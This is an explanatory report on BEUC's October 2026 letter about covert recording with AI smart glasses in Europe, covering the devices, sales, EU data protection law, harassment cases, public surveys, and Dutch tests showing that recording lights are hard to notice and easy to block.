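# BEUC's warning about covert surveillance through smart glasses in Europe

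## The letter, its authors and the devices it concerns

Smart glasses look much like ordinary eyewear but contain a camera, microphones and speakers, and usually connect to an AI assistant. On 22 October 2026 BEUC, the Brussels umbrella body of Europe's national consumer organisations, published a letter about them (reference BEUC-X-2026-096). It went to European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Michael McGrath, and to Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's privacy regulators agree common positions.

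Wearable devices with hidden cameras and AI features "could normalise covert surveillance in everyday life", according to *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe*, the notice BEUC published with the letter. Consumer organisations want the EU to assess the risks, strengthen safeguards and ensure that innovation does not deprive people of their privacy, their safety or control over their personal data. In the notice, BEUC does not name a manufacturer, set a deadline or ask for a sales ban. Six weeks earlier, BEUC's Dutch member, the Consumentenbond, had called for a European ban on Meta's glasses in their current form, according to IO+'s *Consumer Association warns*.

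BEUC makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that someone can film with the glasses unnoticed, a claim about the hardware that anyone with a pair can test. The second is a forecast that such filming could become normal, which depends on how many people buy the glasses and what everyone else comes to tolerate. BEUC also uses the word "hidden", which a manufacturer could object to because the lens is visible at close range and a small light on the frame comes on when the camera does.

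The debate over smart glasses was well under way before BEUC's letter. By mid-September, worries about secret filming had led to calls for stricter rules or a ban, particularly in Britain, according to RTL Today's *Petition in Britain demanding ban* (2026). On 13 October, the EDPB asked for clear warnings to bystanders, the people near the wearer whom the glasses may film or overhear, according to AFP's report in Digital Journal, *EU watchdog says smart glasses must give 'clear warnings' when recording* (2026). On 21 October, the day before the letter, the EU's national governments announced their common position on the data omnibus, a pending bill that would amend the EU's data protection rules. Soares (2026) explains in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train AI* that the changes could make it easier for companies to train AI on recordings from smart glasses.

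Of the letter's addressees, Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, is responsible for digital policy, and McGrath for justice and consumer protection. The Commission has a near-exclusive right to propose EU laws, so a request for stronger safeguards must eventually reach it. Talus's board cannot change the law, but it can tell national regulators and companies how to interpret it.

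### BEUC and the weight of its letters

BEUC stands for Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs, the organisation's French name. Consumer groups from six countries in the European Economic Community founded it in 1962. In January 2026 it had 42 member organisations in 31 countries, according to BEUC's *Our members*. Twenty-five of those countries belong to the EU, and the other six are Albania, Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to BEUC's *Who we are*, a secretariat of more than 50 people in Brussels represents the members to the EU institutions on subjects including food, energy and digital rights.

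BEUC's affiliate members, among them the Consumer Council of Northern Ireland, cannot vote in the general assembly or run for a seat on the executive board. BEUC leaves complaints from individual shoppers to its national members. It receives part of its funding from the EU, but states that the views it publishes are not necessarily the EU's. The letter is a lobbying document from a well-established organisation that openly takes a side, not a regulator's finding, though that is no reason to discount it.

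BEUC routinely writes letters. In July 2026 alone, it lists one on product safety law and another on medical devices with built-in AI. A fairly close precedent for the smart glasses letter dates from December 2016, when BEUC wrote to Tiina Astola, then a senior Commission official, that internet-connected toys put children at risk.

The letter has no legal force, so it cannot open an investigation, take a product off the shelves or oblige the Commission to draft a law. BEUC has a more formal instrument for suspected breaches of consumer law, the "external alert", which goes to the Commission and the network of national consumer protection authorities. It sent one in June 2026 about the environmental claims of four energy companies, including Shell Energy and TotalEnergies, but chose a letter for smart glasses.

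Members of the European Parliament have somewhat more power to press the Commission, because the EU treaties require it to answer their questions. They asked about smart glasses at least twice in 2026. The European Parliament's *Privacy risks and GDPR compliance issues linked to Meta’s smart glasses* (2026) followed investigations by the Swedish newspapers Göteborgs-Posten and Svenska Dagbladet, and members of several political groups signed it. In early June, liberal members asked what the EU could do after reports that men had filmed women without their knowledge and used the footage to promote dating coaching, according to the ALDE Party's *Privacy fears as Meta's AI glasses record the public* (2026).

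A letter can give BEUC influence by putting a common position of consumer groups on the record while officials are still deciding what to do, and by giving sympathetic politicians something to cite. It is hard to tell whether this one changed anyone's mind. Just under six weeks later, Virkkunen told a meeting of EU ministers that safeguards were necessary and that the glasses had to comply with EU law despite their benefits for medicine and for people with disabilities. Soares reports that she also expressed confidence in the existing rules, which falls short of promising to strengthen them. The consumer groups that belong to BEUC can also sue, and the German and Dutch ones did so in November.

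### The parts of a pair of smart glasses

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, describes smart glasses as ordinary glasses or sunglasses with a microphone and a camera in the frame, linked to the wearer's phone, often through a dedicated app (*Smart glasses*, 2026). Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, adds that the frames may hold prescription lenses (*Smart glasses*). A wearer who needs the lenses to see cannot simply take the glasses off at the door of a changing room or a clinic.

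The camera is in the front of the frame and films roughly what the wearer is facing, leaving both hands free. It takes photos and videos, and some wearers use it to stream live. Microphones pick up the wearer's spoken commands and phone calls. Some are sensitive enough to record background conversations that the wearer is not part of, as the EDPB points out in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). Small speakers play music, calls and the assistant's answers. Wearers usually operate the glasses by voice, though some models also respond to a wristband that detects hand gestures.

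Many of the glasses' other functions run outside the frame. Through the phone app, the wearer can use functions the phone already has, such as calls and music, and the glasses may also connect to the internet. The AI assistant answers spoken questions, translates speech or text and identifies objects. The camera can therefore take pictures for the wearer to keep or capture images for the assistant to analyse. A bystander who sees the camera in use cannot tell which it is doing.

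The frame also has a small recording light, which is meant to show bystanders that the camera is on. On Meta's glasses, the light is white and blinks when the wearer takes a photo or video. It is the only part on this list included for bystanders rather than the wearer, and much of the European dispute is about whether people notice and understand it.

CNIL's *g7 dpas compendium of approches on smart glasses* (2026), by the data protection authorities of the G7 countries, sorts smart glasses into four kinds. Basic models play music and make calls, mostly without AI. Standard models, the most common consumer models today, add AI features such as a voice assistant and may have a camera. Augmented reality models also have a built-in screen that shows the wearer messages or videos. Mixed reality models place virtual objects in the wearer's surroundings in three dimensions. BEUC's warning is about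 glasses with cameras, so it applies to most of this range but not to a pair that only plays music.

Smart glasses that describe a scene aloud or warn of a hazard can make a blind person more independent, and live translation helps anyone who does not speak the local language. The CNPD also mentions technicians who receive guidance during a repair, and remote medical consultations. A phone can do much of this too, but the user has to hold it up and point it, which is awkward with a white cane or a spanner in one hand. The hands-free camera that makes the glasses useful in these cases is also what worries BEUC.

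### Sales and makers

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, sold seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. It makes them with EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian eyewear group behind Ray-Ban and Oakley. CIVICUS Lens' *Smart glasses are covert recording devices* (2026) puts Meta's share of the world market at around 76 per cent. (If that share also held in 2025, which is a guess, buyers took home about nine million pairs of all brands that year.)

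Measures of the market's current growth differ widely. The research firm Counterpoint found that worldwide shipments of AI glasses rose by 263 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025. The figure appears in *263 Prozent mehr KI-Brillen* (2026), an advertisement aimed at investors, and its publisher had good reason to choose a striking number. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables grew by only 20 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 at constant exchange rates, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). That category also includes Nuance Audio, the group's glasses with a built-in hearing aid.

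The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Counterpoint counted pairs from all makers over six months, while EssilorLuxottica reported one company's revenue, including another product, over the following three. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that growth has slowed, and KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* also notes signs of moderating growth in smart glasses. Even so, EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) suggests that the whole group's revenue grew by 7.2 per cent on the same basis, so wearables were growing nearly three times as fast as the group overall.

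These figures are global and do not give the number of pairs Europeans own. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so even if every one of the seven million pairs Meta sold in 2025 had gone to a different EU resident, only about one person in 64 would have bought a pair that year. The true proportion must be well below that. Smart glasses are therefore not yet a normal sight in most of Europe, and BEUC's warning has to be judged as a warning about future use.

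Meta and EssilorLuxottica are the most important sellers of smart glasses in Europe today, and they presented more models in the United States in September, according to ABC Bourse's *EssilorLuxottica et Meta dégainent de nouveaux modèles de lunettes connectées* (2026). They sell through opticians as well as electronics shops, which has drawn retailers into the dispute. The chain Hans Anders removed the Ray-Ban Meta models from its Dutch and Belgian shops in October, as Soares notes.

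Google is developing rival glasses with the American eyewear company Warby Parker and the French luxury group Kering, and in late 2025 it expected to launch a first product in 2026, according to *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns*. Samsung is also working on glasses, and Apple may release a pair by the end of 2027, according to Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses*. Alibaba already sells its Quark glasses in China, where Meta's are not on the market.

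In July 2026, the Commission exempted smart glasses from EU rules that require removable batteries, which removed one obstacle to all of them in Europe. The rules had delayed the rollout of Meta's glasses across the EU, and the exemption may bring forward the arrival of products from Google, Samsung and Apple, according to UC Today's *EU Exempts Smart Glasses from Battery Rules in Win for Meta* (2026). BEUC had opposed the exemption, which the Commission granted before the October letter.

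### Personal data and the bodies that protect it

Most of the legal dispute depends on a few terms, including *personal data*, which means any information about an identified or identifiable person. A face in a video or a voice in the background counts if someone could reasonably find out whose it is, even if the wearer doesn't know. A wearer who films a café for ten seconds may collect the personal data of everyone at the tables.

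The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) is the EU's main law on the use of personal data and applies in every member state. It covers recording and storing as well as publishing, so a video can fall under it before anyone has shared it. Its most important exception for smart glasses is for what a private person does for purely personal or household purposes, such as making a holiday video for the family.

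A *data protection authority*, such as the CNIL in France or the CNPD in Luxembourg, is the national regulator that enforces the GDPR. These authorities can investigate and fine companies. They also advise the public. In November, for example, the Dutch authority examined six models and told consumers not to buy smart glasses for general use for now.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings national data protection authorities together so that a company does not face a different interpretation of the same law in each country. Its October statement on smart glasses is not binding, and the EDPB calls the contents "preliminary reflections". The board had taken up the subject nine days before BEUC wrote to it and had not finished considering it.

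### Chronology, February to December 2026

- 13 February: *The New York Times* reports on facial recognition for Meta's smart glasses, a plan that the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and other US groups condemn in March.
- 11 May: The CNIL calls for vigilance and opens an action plan, according to Cadot (2026), in *La CNIL alerte sur les lunettes connectées et ouvre un plan d'action*.
- 12 August: The German group HateAid files a criminal complaint, the subject of Reuters' *Advocacy group files criminal complaint against Meta & retailers over AI glasses* (2026).
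- 10 September: The Dutch Consumentenbond calls for a European ban on Meta's glasses in their current form.
- 13 October: The EDPB adopts its statement on smart glasses.
- 22 October: BEUC publishes its letter to Virkkunen, McGrath and Talus.
- 19 November: The Dutch data protection authority advises consumers against buying the glasses for general use.
- 24 November: The Federation of German Consumer Organisations sues Ray-Ban and starts proceedings against Meta.
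- 26 November: Dutch groups ask an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses; Soares expects a ruling by 24 December.
- Week of 30 November: Virkkunen tells EU ministers that the glasses' benefits do not exempt them from EU law.

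## How the glasses record people unnoticed, and who is harmed

### From the command to the clip

A wearer starts a recording by pressing a button on the frame, speaking a command or, with some models, making a hand gesture. Pressing the button looks like adjusting the glasses. A spoken command is easier to notice, but only for someone within earshot, and the wearer can give it before approaching. The hand gesture is the least revealing, because few people would know what it meant.

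The AI assistant can also switch on the camera or the microphone. The CNIL explains that the system may take a picture if the wearer says "describe what I see", and may record someone's voice if the wearer asks for a translation of what that person is saying. The wearer may not think of either as recording anybody. In the compendium the CNIL published in June, the G7 authorities say that both wearers and bystanders can find it hard to tell when the glasses are capturing data.

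The camera films whatever the wearer faces, so in a conversation, the eye contact that people take for attention keeps the lens on the other person's face. A bystander close enough could notice the lens and perhaps the recording light, though critics doubt that people see the light in time. Audio recording is harder to avoid than filming. Someone standing behind the wearer is out of the shot, but a sensitive microphone may still pick up what they are telling a friend, and nothing in the wearer's posture would warn them.

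The photos and videos then pass to the wearer's phone, where the wearer can post them like any others. A bystander could see only a person looking at a phone. If the wearer live-streams instead, strangers may be watching before the person being filmed has any chance to object.

Smart glasses can be detected through the Bluetooth signals they use to connect to a phone. Antizuck, a three-dollar iPhone app that scans for these signals nearby, reached third place among paid apps in Apple's App Store in late July 2026. Its sales suggest that people are worried about being recorded, but the app gives them limited protection. Pero (2026), in *The Viral Smart Glasses-Sniffing App Is Informative, but Anticlimactic*, found that it recognised a pair of Ray-Ban Metas but worked only some of the time. The app also detects glasses rather than recording, so an alert doesn't mean that anyone is filming.

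### Why a phone is different

Anyone who wants to film secretly can already hold a phone at hip height, as a defender of smart glasses could fairly point out. The CNIL distinguishes the two devices by what the user has to do. The user has to take a phone out of a pocket and point it at something, and the phone "only sees what its user shows it", whereas the glasses film everything the wearer looks at.

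A visible camera also lets people walk away, behave differently or ask the person filming to stop, as Tom Sulston of the Australian group Digital Rights Watch argued in an interview with CIVICUS Lens. He added that people who see somebody else being filmed can respond too. A friend or passer-by can step in when a man holds a phone in a woman's face, but has no reason to when he seems to be just talking to her.

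This argument is much stronger for a conversation than for a crowd. In a busy square, hardly anyone notices who is filming with a phone, so glasses change little for the people in the background. At one metre, a phone pointed at someone's face is almost impossible to miss, but a pair of glasses looks ordinary. Most of the documented European cases happened at about that distance.

### Women filmed in conversation

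The French association e-Enfance, which runs the national helpline for victims of online abuse, says the cases tend to follow a pattern. A man in smart glasses approaches a young woman, films her discreetly, tries to provoke a reaction or make her uncomfortable, and then publishes the video. The association has received about thirty reports connected with such videos, according to Yaktu's *À Paris, des enquêtes après des femmes filmées à leur insu* (2026).

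By 18 September 2026, Paris prosecutors were investigating sexual harassment cases involving the glasses (Howcroft, *Paris prosecutors investigate sexual harassment cases involving smart glasses*, 2026). Four days later, RTL's *Lunettes connectées* (2026) reported several investigations following complaints from women. Most of what is known about them concerns invasion of privacy, but Yaktu adds that some also cover sexual assault, where the man touched the woman without her consent. It is unclear which brand the men wore (B.T., *Frankrig undersøger brug af intelligente briller til at filme kvinder*, 2026), so the cases can't simply be attributed to Meta, whatever its market share.

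One Frenchwoman learned only afterwards that a man had recorded her, and she reported him to the police. "I felt like I'd been tricked," she told the broadcaster France 24, and said she did not want her family to find the video. Tech Times UK's *'Like He Had Betrayed My Confidence'* (2026) includes her account and that of a man who repeatedly asks women personal questions meant to embarrass them online. The men earn money from the videos. Prosecutors say the offence can bring up to two years in prison and a fine of €45,000. The CNIL cites a lower maximum of one year for recording someone's image without consent in a private place, which does not include a pavement.

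In one case in London, a man approached a 21-year-old shop worker on her lunch break, commented on her red hair, kept talking as they got into a lift and asked for her phone number. His video, which showed her number, got 1.3 million views on TikTok, and she received a wave of messages. "I just wanted to cry," she told the BBC. The man had posted dozens of secretly filmed videos as tips for approaching women.

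The video of another London woman reached about 40,000 views before platforms began to remove it. When she contacted the account to ask for its removal, the man offered to delete it as a "paid service", according to *New fear* (Stahie, 2026). Police opened an investigation, and TikTok reportedly banned the account for bullying and harassment.

In all of these cases, much of the damage came from publishing the footage. A man could have done the same with another kind of hidden camera, but the glasses made the footage easy to get. The women spoke as they would to a single stranger, and had no chance to decide whether they wanted a huge audience to hear them.

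The practice also occurs outside Europe. Researchers at the University of Sydney (2026) are analysing hundreds of social media videos linked to "pick-up artists", men who teach and film techniques for approaching women. The wearer tries to get a woman's phone number or Instagram name, then shares the encounter for entertainment and to impress other men. Some of the women were at work, at the gym or on the beach in swimwear. Because the researchers chose videos from this scene, they can describe how these men operate but can't estimate what share of wearers behave this way. The nickname in the headline of Cole (2026), *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women*, doesn't reflect that distinction.

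Politicians have linked smart glasses to violence against women. Five EU governments, including France and Germany, cite new forms of gender violence as one of the risks, according to Soares. On 4 November, the British Liberal Democrat Anna Sabine opened a parliamentary debate about smart glasses and violence against women and girls (Hansard, *Violence against Women and Girls*, 2026).

### Other people harmed, and how many

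Secret filming has also happened in private. A man pleaded guilty to voyeurism at Warrington Magistrates' Court, in north-west England, after using smart glasses to record sex with a woman without her explicit consent. He was reportedly fined rather than jailed, according to Doughty Street Chambers, a group of London barristers.

Women are targets, and so are homeless people, whom British influencers have filmed with smart glasses to attract viewers (Elton, 2026, *How smart glasses are being used to exploit homeless people*). Someone who lives on the street has little chance of getting out of view, and perhaps less chance than most of ever finding the video.

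Wearers can also use the glasses to deceive people without filming them. In a 2026 case at the High Court in London, a judge rejected a witness's evidence after finding that someone had coached him through smart glasses connected to his phone while he testified, as Doughty Street Chambers reports. Some courts and examination halls now restrict the glasses.

About thirty reports, several investigations and a few hundred videos are a small number compared with the seven million pairs that Meta sold in 2025. They show that the harm is real and recurring, but not how common it is. The true number of cases could be much higher, because a woman who never learns that she was recorded cannot complain. In most of the known cases, the man published the video and someone recognised her. Footage that a wearer keeps on his phone or shares in a private chat would rarely reach the police. Even a complaint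 may achieve nothing. In one British case, the police reportedly opened an investigation but had too little information to take it further.

### Surveillance between ordinary people

The influencers film for an audience. In *The connected gaze*, the sociologist Yann Bruna of the University of Paris-Nanterre examines what less conspicuous wearers do and what people without the glasses think of them (Bruna, 2026). He interviewed 22 people between March and August 2026, seven of whom used smart glasses. The EDPB commissioned and paid for the study after a proposal from the CNIL, and published it alongside its October statement, but the views are Bruna's and not the board's.

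The users' reasons for filming were mostly harmless. They liked filming a concert or a landscape from their own point of view without stopping to take out a phone. One man who had forgotten his glasses on a beach walk was frustrated because he found his phone a poor substitute for sharing exactly what he saw. Younger interviewees valued the immersive videos for Instagram and TikTok, and one person mentioned filming shelves being stacked in a hypermarket. Users also complained that they could not zoom and that the camera caught only part of what they saw.

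More troublingly, Bruna finds that people also use the glasses, or imagine using them, to watch one another and gather proof. He writes of a "judicialization of everyday life", in which people expect disputes and film so that they will have evidence. The idea also tempts some non-users, whom Bruna describes under the heading "If I had those…" as torn between resistance and regret. He finds that the same people are increasingly both wearers and victims.

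A tenant whose landlord threatens her, or a cyclist whom a driver forces off the road, may have good reason to record evidence. But the other person does not know about the camera and cannot record in return. Bruna also finds that people differ widely in how well they understand and use the glasses, which adds to the wearer's advantage.

Twenty-two interviews can show that such motives exist and how people explain them, but not how many wearers share them. The EDPB is suitably careful in its summary, writing that the glasses are "sometimes" becoming instruments of surveillance between individuals. Bruna also found his users mainly through social media groups for smart glasses enthusiasts, and his non-users through chains of personal contacts. He tried to include rural people and people with less education and cultural confidence. Nearly everyone he spoke to meant Meta's Ray-Ban models when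 they said "connected glasses", so the study provides little evidence about other brands.

### What blind and disabled wearers gain

Bruna says the assistant's spoken descriptions of a scene are particularly useful for people with visual disabilities, a point he heard from an interviewee who is a former podiatrist. The G7 authorities say smart glasses can, for example, enhance the remaining sight of people who have lost their peripheral vision and warn them of hazards. They cite a research system for this and also mention help with hearing.

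In the survey that the CNIL commissioned in January 2026, 78 per cent of French respondents agreed that smart glasses can help some people with disabilities and only 6 per cent disagreed. No other statement about the glasses, for or against, received as much support. Most of those respondents were judging on other people's behalf, though, and nine in ten had never tried a pair. Neither the CNIL's warning nor its survey includes figures on how many blind people wear the glasses, how often they use the descriptions or how accurate they find them.

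Even if few wearers are blind, a sensible rule should take their needs into account. The CNIL advises wearers to inform the people around them and to avoid using the glasses where nobody expects them. A sighted person at a dinner party can easily do both. A blind person looking for the reception desk of a clinic may not know who is nearby, and needs the camera in the kind of place where the CNIL is most worried about it. But the wearer doesn't have to keep or post a video to get a spoken description of the surroundings. Blind wearers would therefore lose very little from a ban on publishing footage of strangers, but a great deal from a ban on the camera.

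### What the French told the CNIL

The same survey is the best source on what bystanders in France think. LINC, the CNIL's innovation laboratory, ran it with the polling company Toluna Harris Interactive. The pollsters questioned 2,128 adults online from 22 to 29 January 2026 and used quotas for sex, age, occupation, region and size of town to make the sample resemble the population. A sample of that size usually has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

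The most widely repeated result is that 67 per cent of respondents see a threat to privacy, a figure that the Polish data protection authority, UODO, reprints in a leaflet for the public. *Les Français et les lunettes connectées* (Potéreau and Gouttefangeas, 2026) includes the full questionnaire. The statement that people agreed with mentioned, in brackets, photos and videos taken without consent and the surveillance of individuals, so respondents saw these worrying examples as they answered. When the pollsters asked an open question about what smart glasses brought to mind, only 2 per cent of those who had heard of them mentioned privacy, while more than six times as many mentioned artificial intelligence.

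The 67 per cent figure is still useful. It suggests that in January most people had not thought much about the matter and became concerned when somebody raised it. The survey also predates the Paris investigations and September's news coverage, so an open question might well get different answers today.

Eighty-six per cent of survey respondents would mind if someone photographed or filmed them with smart glasses without telling them, and 57 per cent would definitely mind. Among women, 65 per cent would definitely mind. Ninety-one per cent of respondents want to know when it happens. Eighty-one per cent thought the glasses carried a higher risk of filming without consent than phones. This is a belief rather than a measurement, but it matches how the devices work.

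Men and women also differ over whether they want a pair. In *How do the French view smart glasses?*, Biéri (2026) reports that 36 per cent of respondents would like a pair and 1 per cent already had one. Among men aged 25 to 34, 64 per cent would like a pair, against 44 per cent of women of the same age and 12 per cent of women over 65. Women were more likely than average to expect to feel mistrust, unease or irritation near a wearer.

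### Could covert filming become normal?

The CNIL's warning of June 2026 explains more fully BEUC's fear that covert surveillance could become normal. Because the glasses are fairly cheap, anyone might soon be wearing a camera in the street, in shops, at work or at home, which could lead to "a saturation of the social space by sensors". Surveillance would then come mainly from moving, almost invisible cameras rather than from regulated, fixed cameras that people can recognise. People would constantly wonder whether someone was recording them. They would feel watched and begin to censor themselves, and would eventually be less free to speak, meet and demonstrate.

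The EDPB makes a milder version of the same argument. It describes a "subtle social effect", in which people behave less spontaneously and conform more because they feel under threat of surveillance. It says this could happen even when they recognize the glasses as smart glasses.

There is no serious doubt that the glasses can film people unnoticed. The evidence that they will become widespread is weaker. Few people own a pair so far, so their spread is still mostly a forecast, but far more would like one. In a survey, 36 per cent of French adults said they would like a pair, and 91 per cent of that group expect to take photos or videos with it, which comes to about a third of all French adults. However, saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to buying, and many of these people will never buy a pair.

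The CNIL presents the change in behaviour as a prediction, using "could" at nearly every step, and offers no measurement of self-censorship. In its survey, 41 per cent of people expected to feel wary near a wearer, 30 per cent curious and 24 per cent ill at ease. The survey did not ask whether anyone had kept quiet, left a room or stayed away from a demonstration because of smart glasses. With so few pairs in use, there would have been few cases to find.

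The doubt that the CNIL describes can arise even when few people wear smart glasses, because any ordinary-looking pair might contain a camera. A few widely shared videos could spread that doubt faster than the glasses themselves catch on.

Covert filming could become normal in the sense of being common while most people still hate it, and with 86 per cent saying they would mind, it is far from accepted. There is a hint in the survey that acceptance could grow. Among people who had tried smart glasses, 70 per cent wanted a pair, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not, and they were also more likely to expect a positive reaction to meeting a wearer. A single survey cannot show whether familiarity reduces suspicion, which is more or less what BEUC fears, or whether enthusiasts try new gadgets first.

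The nearest precedent is Google Glass, a head-worn computer with a camera, which met such hostility that some bars banned it in 2013, before its official release. The story that strangers kept punching its wearers in the face is mostly legend. In *Did Google Glass Wearers Actually Get Punched in the Face?*, Novak (2026) found no clear case of it. But the backlash was real, and it shows that the public can refuse a wearable camera. Google Glass was also easy to spot, so a bar owner could turn away anyone wearing it. A ban on smart glasses that look like ordinary Ray-Bans depends largely on customers' honesty.

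## The recording light and the tests of it

When smart glasses look like ordinary glasses, bystanders can tell they are being filmed only from the recording light, and much of the industry's defence relies on it. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital companies, argues that makers know people worry about being filmed without noticing, and that current models therefore often have an easily recognisable light.

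The recording light protects bystanders only if they can see it in ordinary surroundings and know what it means. The camera must also stop when the light is blocked, because otherwise anyone who wants to record secretly can cover it. If half the people near a wearer saw the light and half of those understood it, only a quarter would know the camera was recording, even if the wearer made no attempt to hide the light.

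The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested six pairs of smart glasses in September and October 2026 and announced its findings on 19 November. According to KBY Technologies' *AI Camera Glasses*, all six were on sale in the Netherlands, at prices that the news site The Register put at under €100 to over €500. The AP also tested two of the pairs for longer, in staged situations where a wrong answer from the AI assistant could hurt somebody. It has not named any of the brands.

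### Whether bystanders can see the light

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) tested six pairs of AI camera glasses. Only one had a light that stands out from some distance in everyday conditions, according to the anoni.net community's *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026). Most of the others had a white light, and some lights were too dim or did not blink. The AP concluded that bystanders can hardly see whether someone is filming them, according to Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026).

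This is hard to reconcile with Bitkom's description of the light as "easily recognisable". Bitkom represents the industry and was describing current models in general, while the AP examined six pairs and has no product to sell. Six is a small sample, but a result of one in six would be surprising if most models had an easily visible light.

White is probably a poor colour for a recording light. Daylight, shop lighting and reflections on a lens are all whitish, so a small white light has little to set it apart without the blinking. A light on the front of the frame is also no use to someone sitting beside or behind the wearer, whose voice the microphones may still pick up.

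The light should be easiest to notice face to face, when it is only a few centimetres from the eyes the bystander is looking at. Yet most of the women in the French and British cases were filmed at about this distance. Photos are even harder to notice than videos, because the wearer already has the picture by the time anyone notices the light blink.

The Consumentenbond, BEUC's Dutch member, tested the Ray-Ban Meta glasses specifically, so its results, unlike the AP's, can be attributed to one maker. It ran the test after Meta's update of 2 September and published its findings eight days later. According to IO+, it found that wearers could use the camera "relatively easily" without people nearby realising. That is a judgement rather than a measured rate of how often people miss the light, but it does show that the market leader's glasses still had the problem in September.

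### Whether bystanders know what it means

Someone can see a small white light and ignore it, because people have learned to ignore most of the lights on earphones and other gadgets.

In a survey by the German group HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, 61 per cent of respondents did not recognise the light as a recording signal. If that figure holds for the public, at most 39 per cent of bystanders would understand the light, even if all of them saw it. In the same survey, 65 per cent could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones, though some of them might still guess correctly.

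Answers to questions like these depend heavily on what respondents see. A still photograph of a lit frame leaves out the blinking, which makes the light harder to interpret. But respondents have time to study the picture and know there must be something to notice, unlike passers-by. HateAid also has a stake in the answer, because it wants Germany to ban the sale of one of Meta's models. In *Big Brother is watching*, it demands that smart glasses be clearly identifiable, for example through colour-coded marking of the camera.

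Unlike a recording light, a coloured mark would show at all times that the glasses contain a camera, so bystanders would not have to notice a blinking light. HateAid points out that 41 million people in Germany, about half the population, wear glasses, which explains why bystanders first assume that a pair of glasses has no camera. But wearers, including blind people, would have a conspicuous mark on their faces even when the camera was off. The mark would also spoil the ordinary look that helps to sell the glasses.

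Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026) reports that the AP judged in September, before it had finished testing the six pairs, that the light is not enough to inform people properly. Its objection therefore does not depend on some of the lights being dim. A bystander who sees and understands the light knows that the camera is on, but not what the wearer or the manufacturer will do with the images. Data protection law determines how much bystanders have to be told, and the EDPB has suggested additional signals.

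In a poll for Bitkom, 82 per cent of Germans considered it important that smart glasses show bystanders clearly when they are recording. Support was above 80 per cent in nearly every age group and similar among men (84 per cent) and women (81 per cent). The pollsters interviewed 1,164 people aged 16 and over by telephone between mid-May and mid-June, according to Bitkom's *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (2026). Of those polled, 43 per cent had used such glasses or would like to, but 76 per cent did not want others to record them with a pair, and 62 per cent would not let a wearer into their home.

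Bitkom's chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, says that bystanders must be able to tell unmistakably, at any time, when the glasses are recording pictures or sound, and that secret recording should carry stiff penalties. He rejects blanket bans because phones, dashcams, action cameras and body cameras have already put cameras everywhere in public. A light that comes on with the camera can't meet his standard, because it doesn't show whether the microphones are recording.

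There is little research on how often people notice such a light without being told to look for it. TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, has invited volunteers to take part in *Seeing the Recording*, a study of how people perceive different recording indicators on smart glasses. Participants spend about 15 minutes watching short videos of social situations and then answering questions about their perceptions and opinions.

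An experiment of this kind can show which signals people find clearer or more acceptable. It is less suited to measuring whether they would notice one in a café. The volunteers know that the study is about indicators, and the invitation suggests that they turn up their screen brightness. A more realistic test would put a wearer with a lit recording light in front of people who are busy with something else, and ask them afterwards what they saw. (The experimenter could light the lamp without recording anything, which would avoid filming people secretly in order to study secret filming.)

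### Whether the camera stops when someone blocks the light

Five of the six pairs the AP tested kept recording after the testers covered the light. According to the AP, the manufacturers say this should not be possible. The sixth pair stopped, which supports the AP's view that it is technically possible for glasses to detect a blocked light and switch off the camera.

If the pair that stopped was also the one with the noticeable light, one model passed both tests and the other five failed both. Otherwise, none of the six passed both.

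Bitkom wrote in August that many models automatically switch off the camera when someone covers the light. That seems to conflict with the AP's count of one model in six, but both could be roughly right because some models sell far more than others. Meta has about three quarters of the world market, so if its glasses have this safeguard, most pairs in use have it even though most models don't. If Meta's glasses were among the five that kept recording, the safeguard would be rare among both models and pairs in use.

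Because the AP has not named the brands, outsiders can't tell which of these is true. Meta, the Chinese companies TCL/RayNeo and Rokid, and Taiwan's HTC offer camera glasses in the Netherlands, according to InternetUA's *Регулятор у Нідерландах закликав не купувати розумні окуляри з ШІ* (2026), citing Reuters. One guess is that the sample of six included the market leader, since leaving it out would be odd. After the AP published its findings, Meta said it was considering whether to respond. The other three companies did not answer immediately because the questions reached them outside office hours.

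Meta had announced further safeguards in July. Its smart glasses would disable the camera when they detected that someone had physically tampered with the light or destroyed it, and Meta would remove ads and accounts selling modification services from its platforms. The anoni.net community takes this account from the technology site Digital Trends. The second measure suggests that people already sell such modifications and that some have used Meta's platforms to find customers.

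Meta's July promise concerns tampering with the glasses' hardware, while the AP measured the effect of covering the light. A sensor that detects one may miss the other. The AP's results therefore don't show that Meta has broken its promise, and keeping the promise wouldn't necessarily solve the problem the AP measured. The Consumentenbond's test is more relevant to Meta because it concerned Meta's own glasses after the September update. Even so, its result is compatible with safeguards that work exactly as Meta describes. If the light is on and people overlook it, there is no tampering to detect, so the glasses keep recording.

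The same reasoning applies to the women whom men filmed in the street. Either the men had disabled or blocked the light, or it was on and the women missed it or did not know what it meant. A better safeguard against tampering would have helped only in the first case, and the light itself has to change to address the second.

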